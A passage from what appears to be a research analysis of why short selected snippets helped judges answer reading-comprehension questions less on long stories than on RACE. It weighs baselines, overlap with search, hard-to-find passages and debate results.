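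### How much room was left to improve

Judges with the story alone were right about 67% of the time, and careful readers score about 90%, so snippets could have added about 23 points. On RACE, the gap between no text and the full passage was 30 points. The room for improvement was about a quarter smaller on the long stories than on RACE, but the gain from snippets was about 70% smaller, so limited room can't be the whole explanation.

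Judges may also have gained little because the snippets duplicated what they could find by searching. If the snippets covered everything judges could find, judges would have known the same 46% of the answers from snippets alone, after correcting for guessing. If the snippets covered none of it, judges would have known only 12%. These extremes correspond to accuracies of 73% and 56%, so the snippets alone could have been quite informative or nearly useless.

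### Which explanations survive

The different baselines must explain part of the gap between RACE and the long stories, because judges who can search a story need less help than judges who have no text. Overlap between the snippets and what judges found by searching probably reduced the long-story gain further. Neither factor implies that extracts are less informative for hard questions. The debates are also evidence against that idea, since judges who saw quotes and arguments scored about 28 points above the no-text floor on HARD questions.

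The most convincing explanation for the difference between HARD and easier questions is that the passages needed to answer HARD questions are difficult to find by searching. This explanation applies best to extracts selected by a simple program, and the only direct evidence for it comes from old models. Ambiguous questions probably reduce the benefit of selected passages a little. Misleading quotes could reduce it much more when the person choosing them wants the judge to be wrong, but there is no good evidence that this happens more often on harder questions.

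Scattered evidence is still a plausible explanation, especially for questions that require a judge to connect several events, because snippets can show the events without showing how they are related. But this doesn't explain why written arguments, which could have pointed out the connections, didn't improve accuracy in the snippet experiment.
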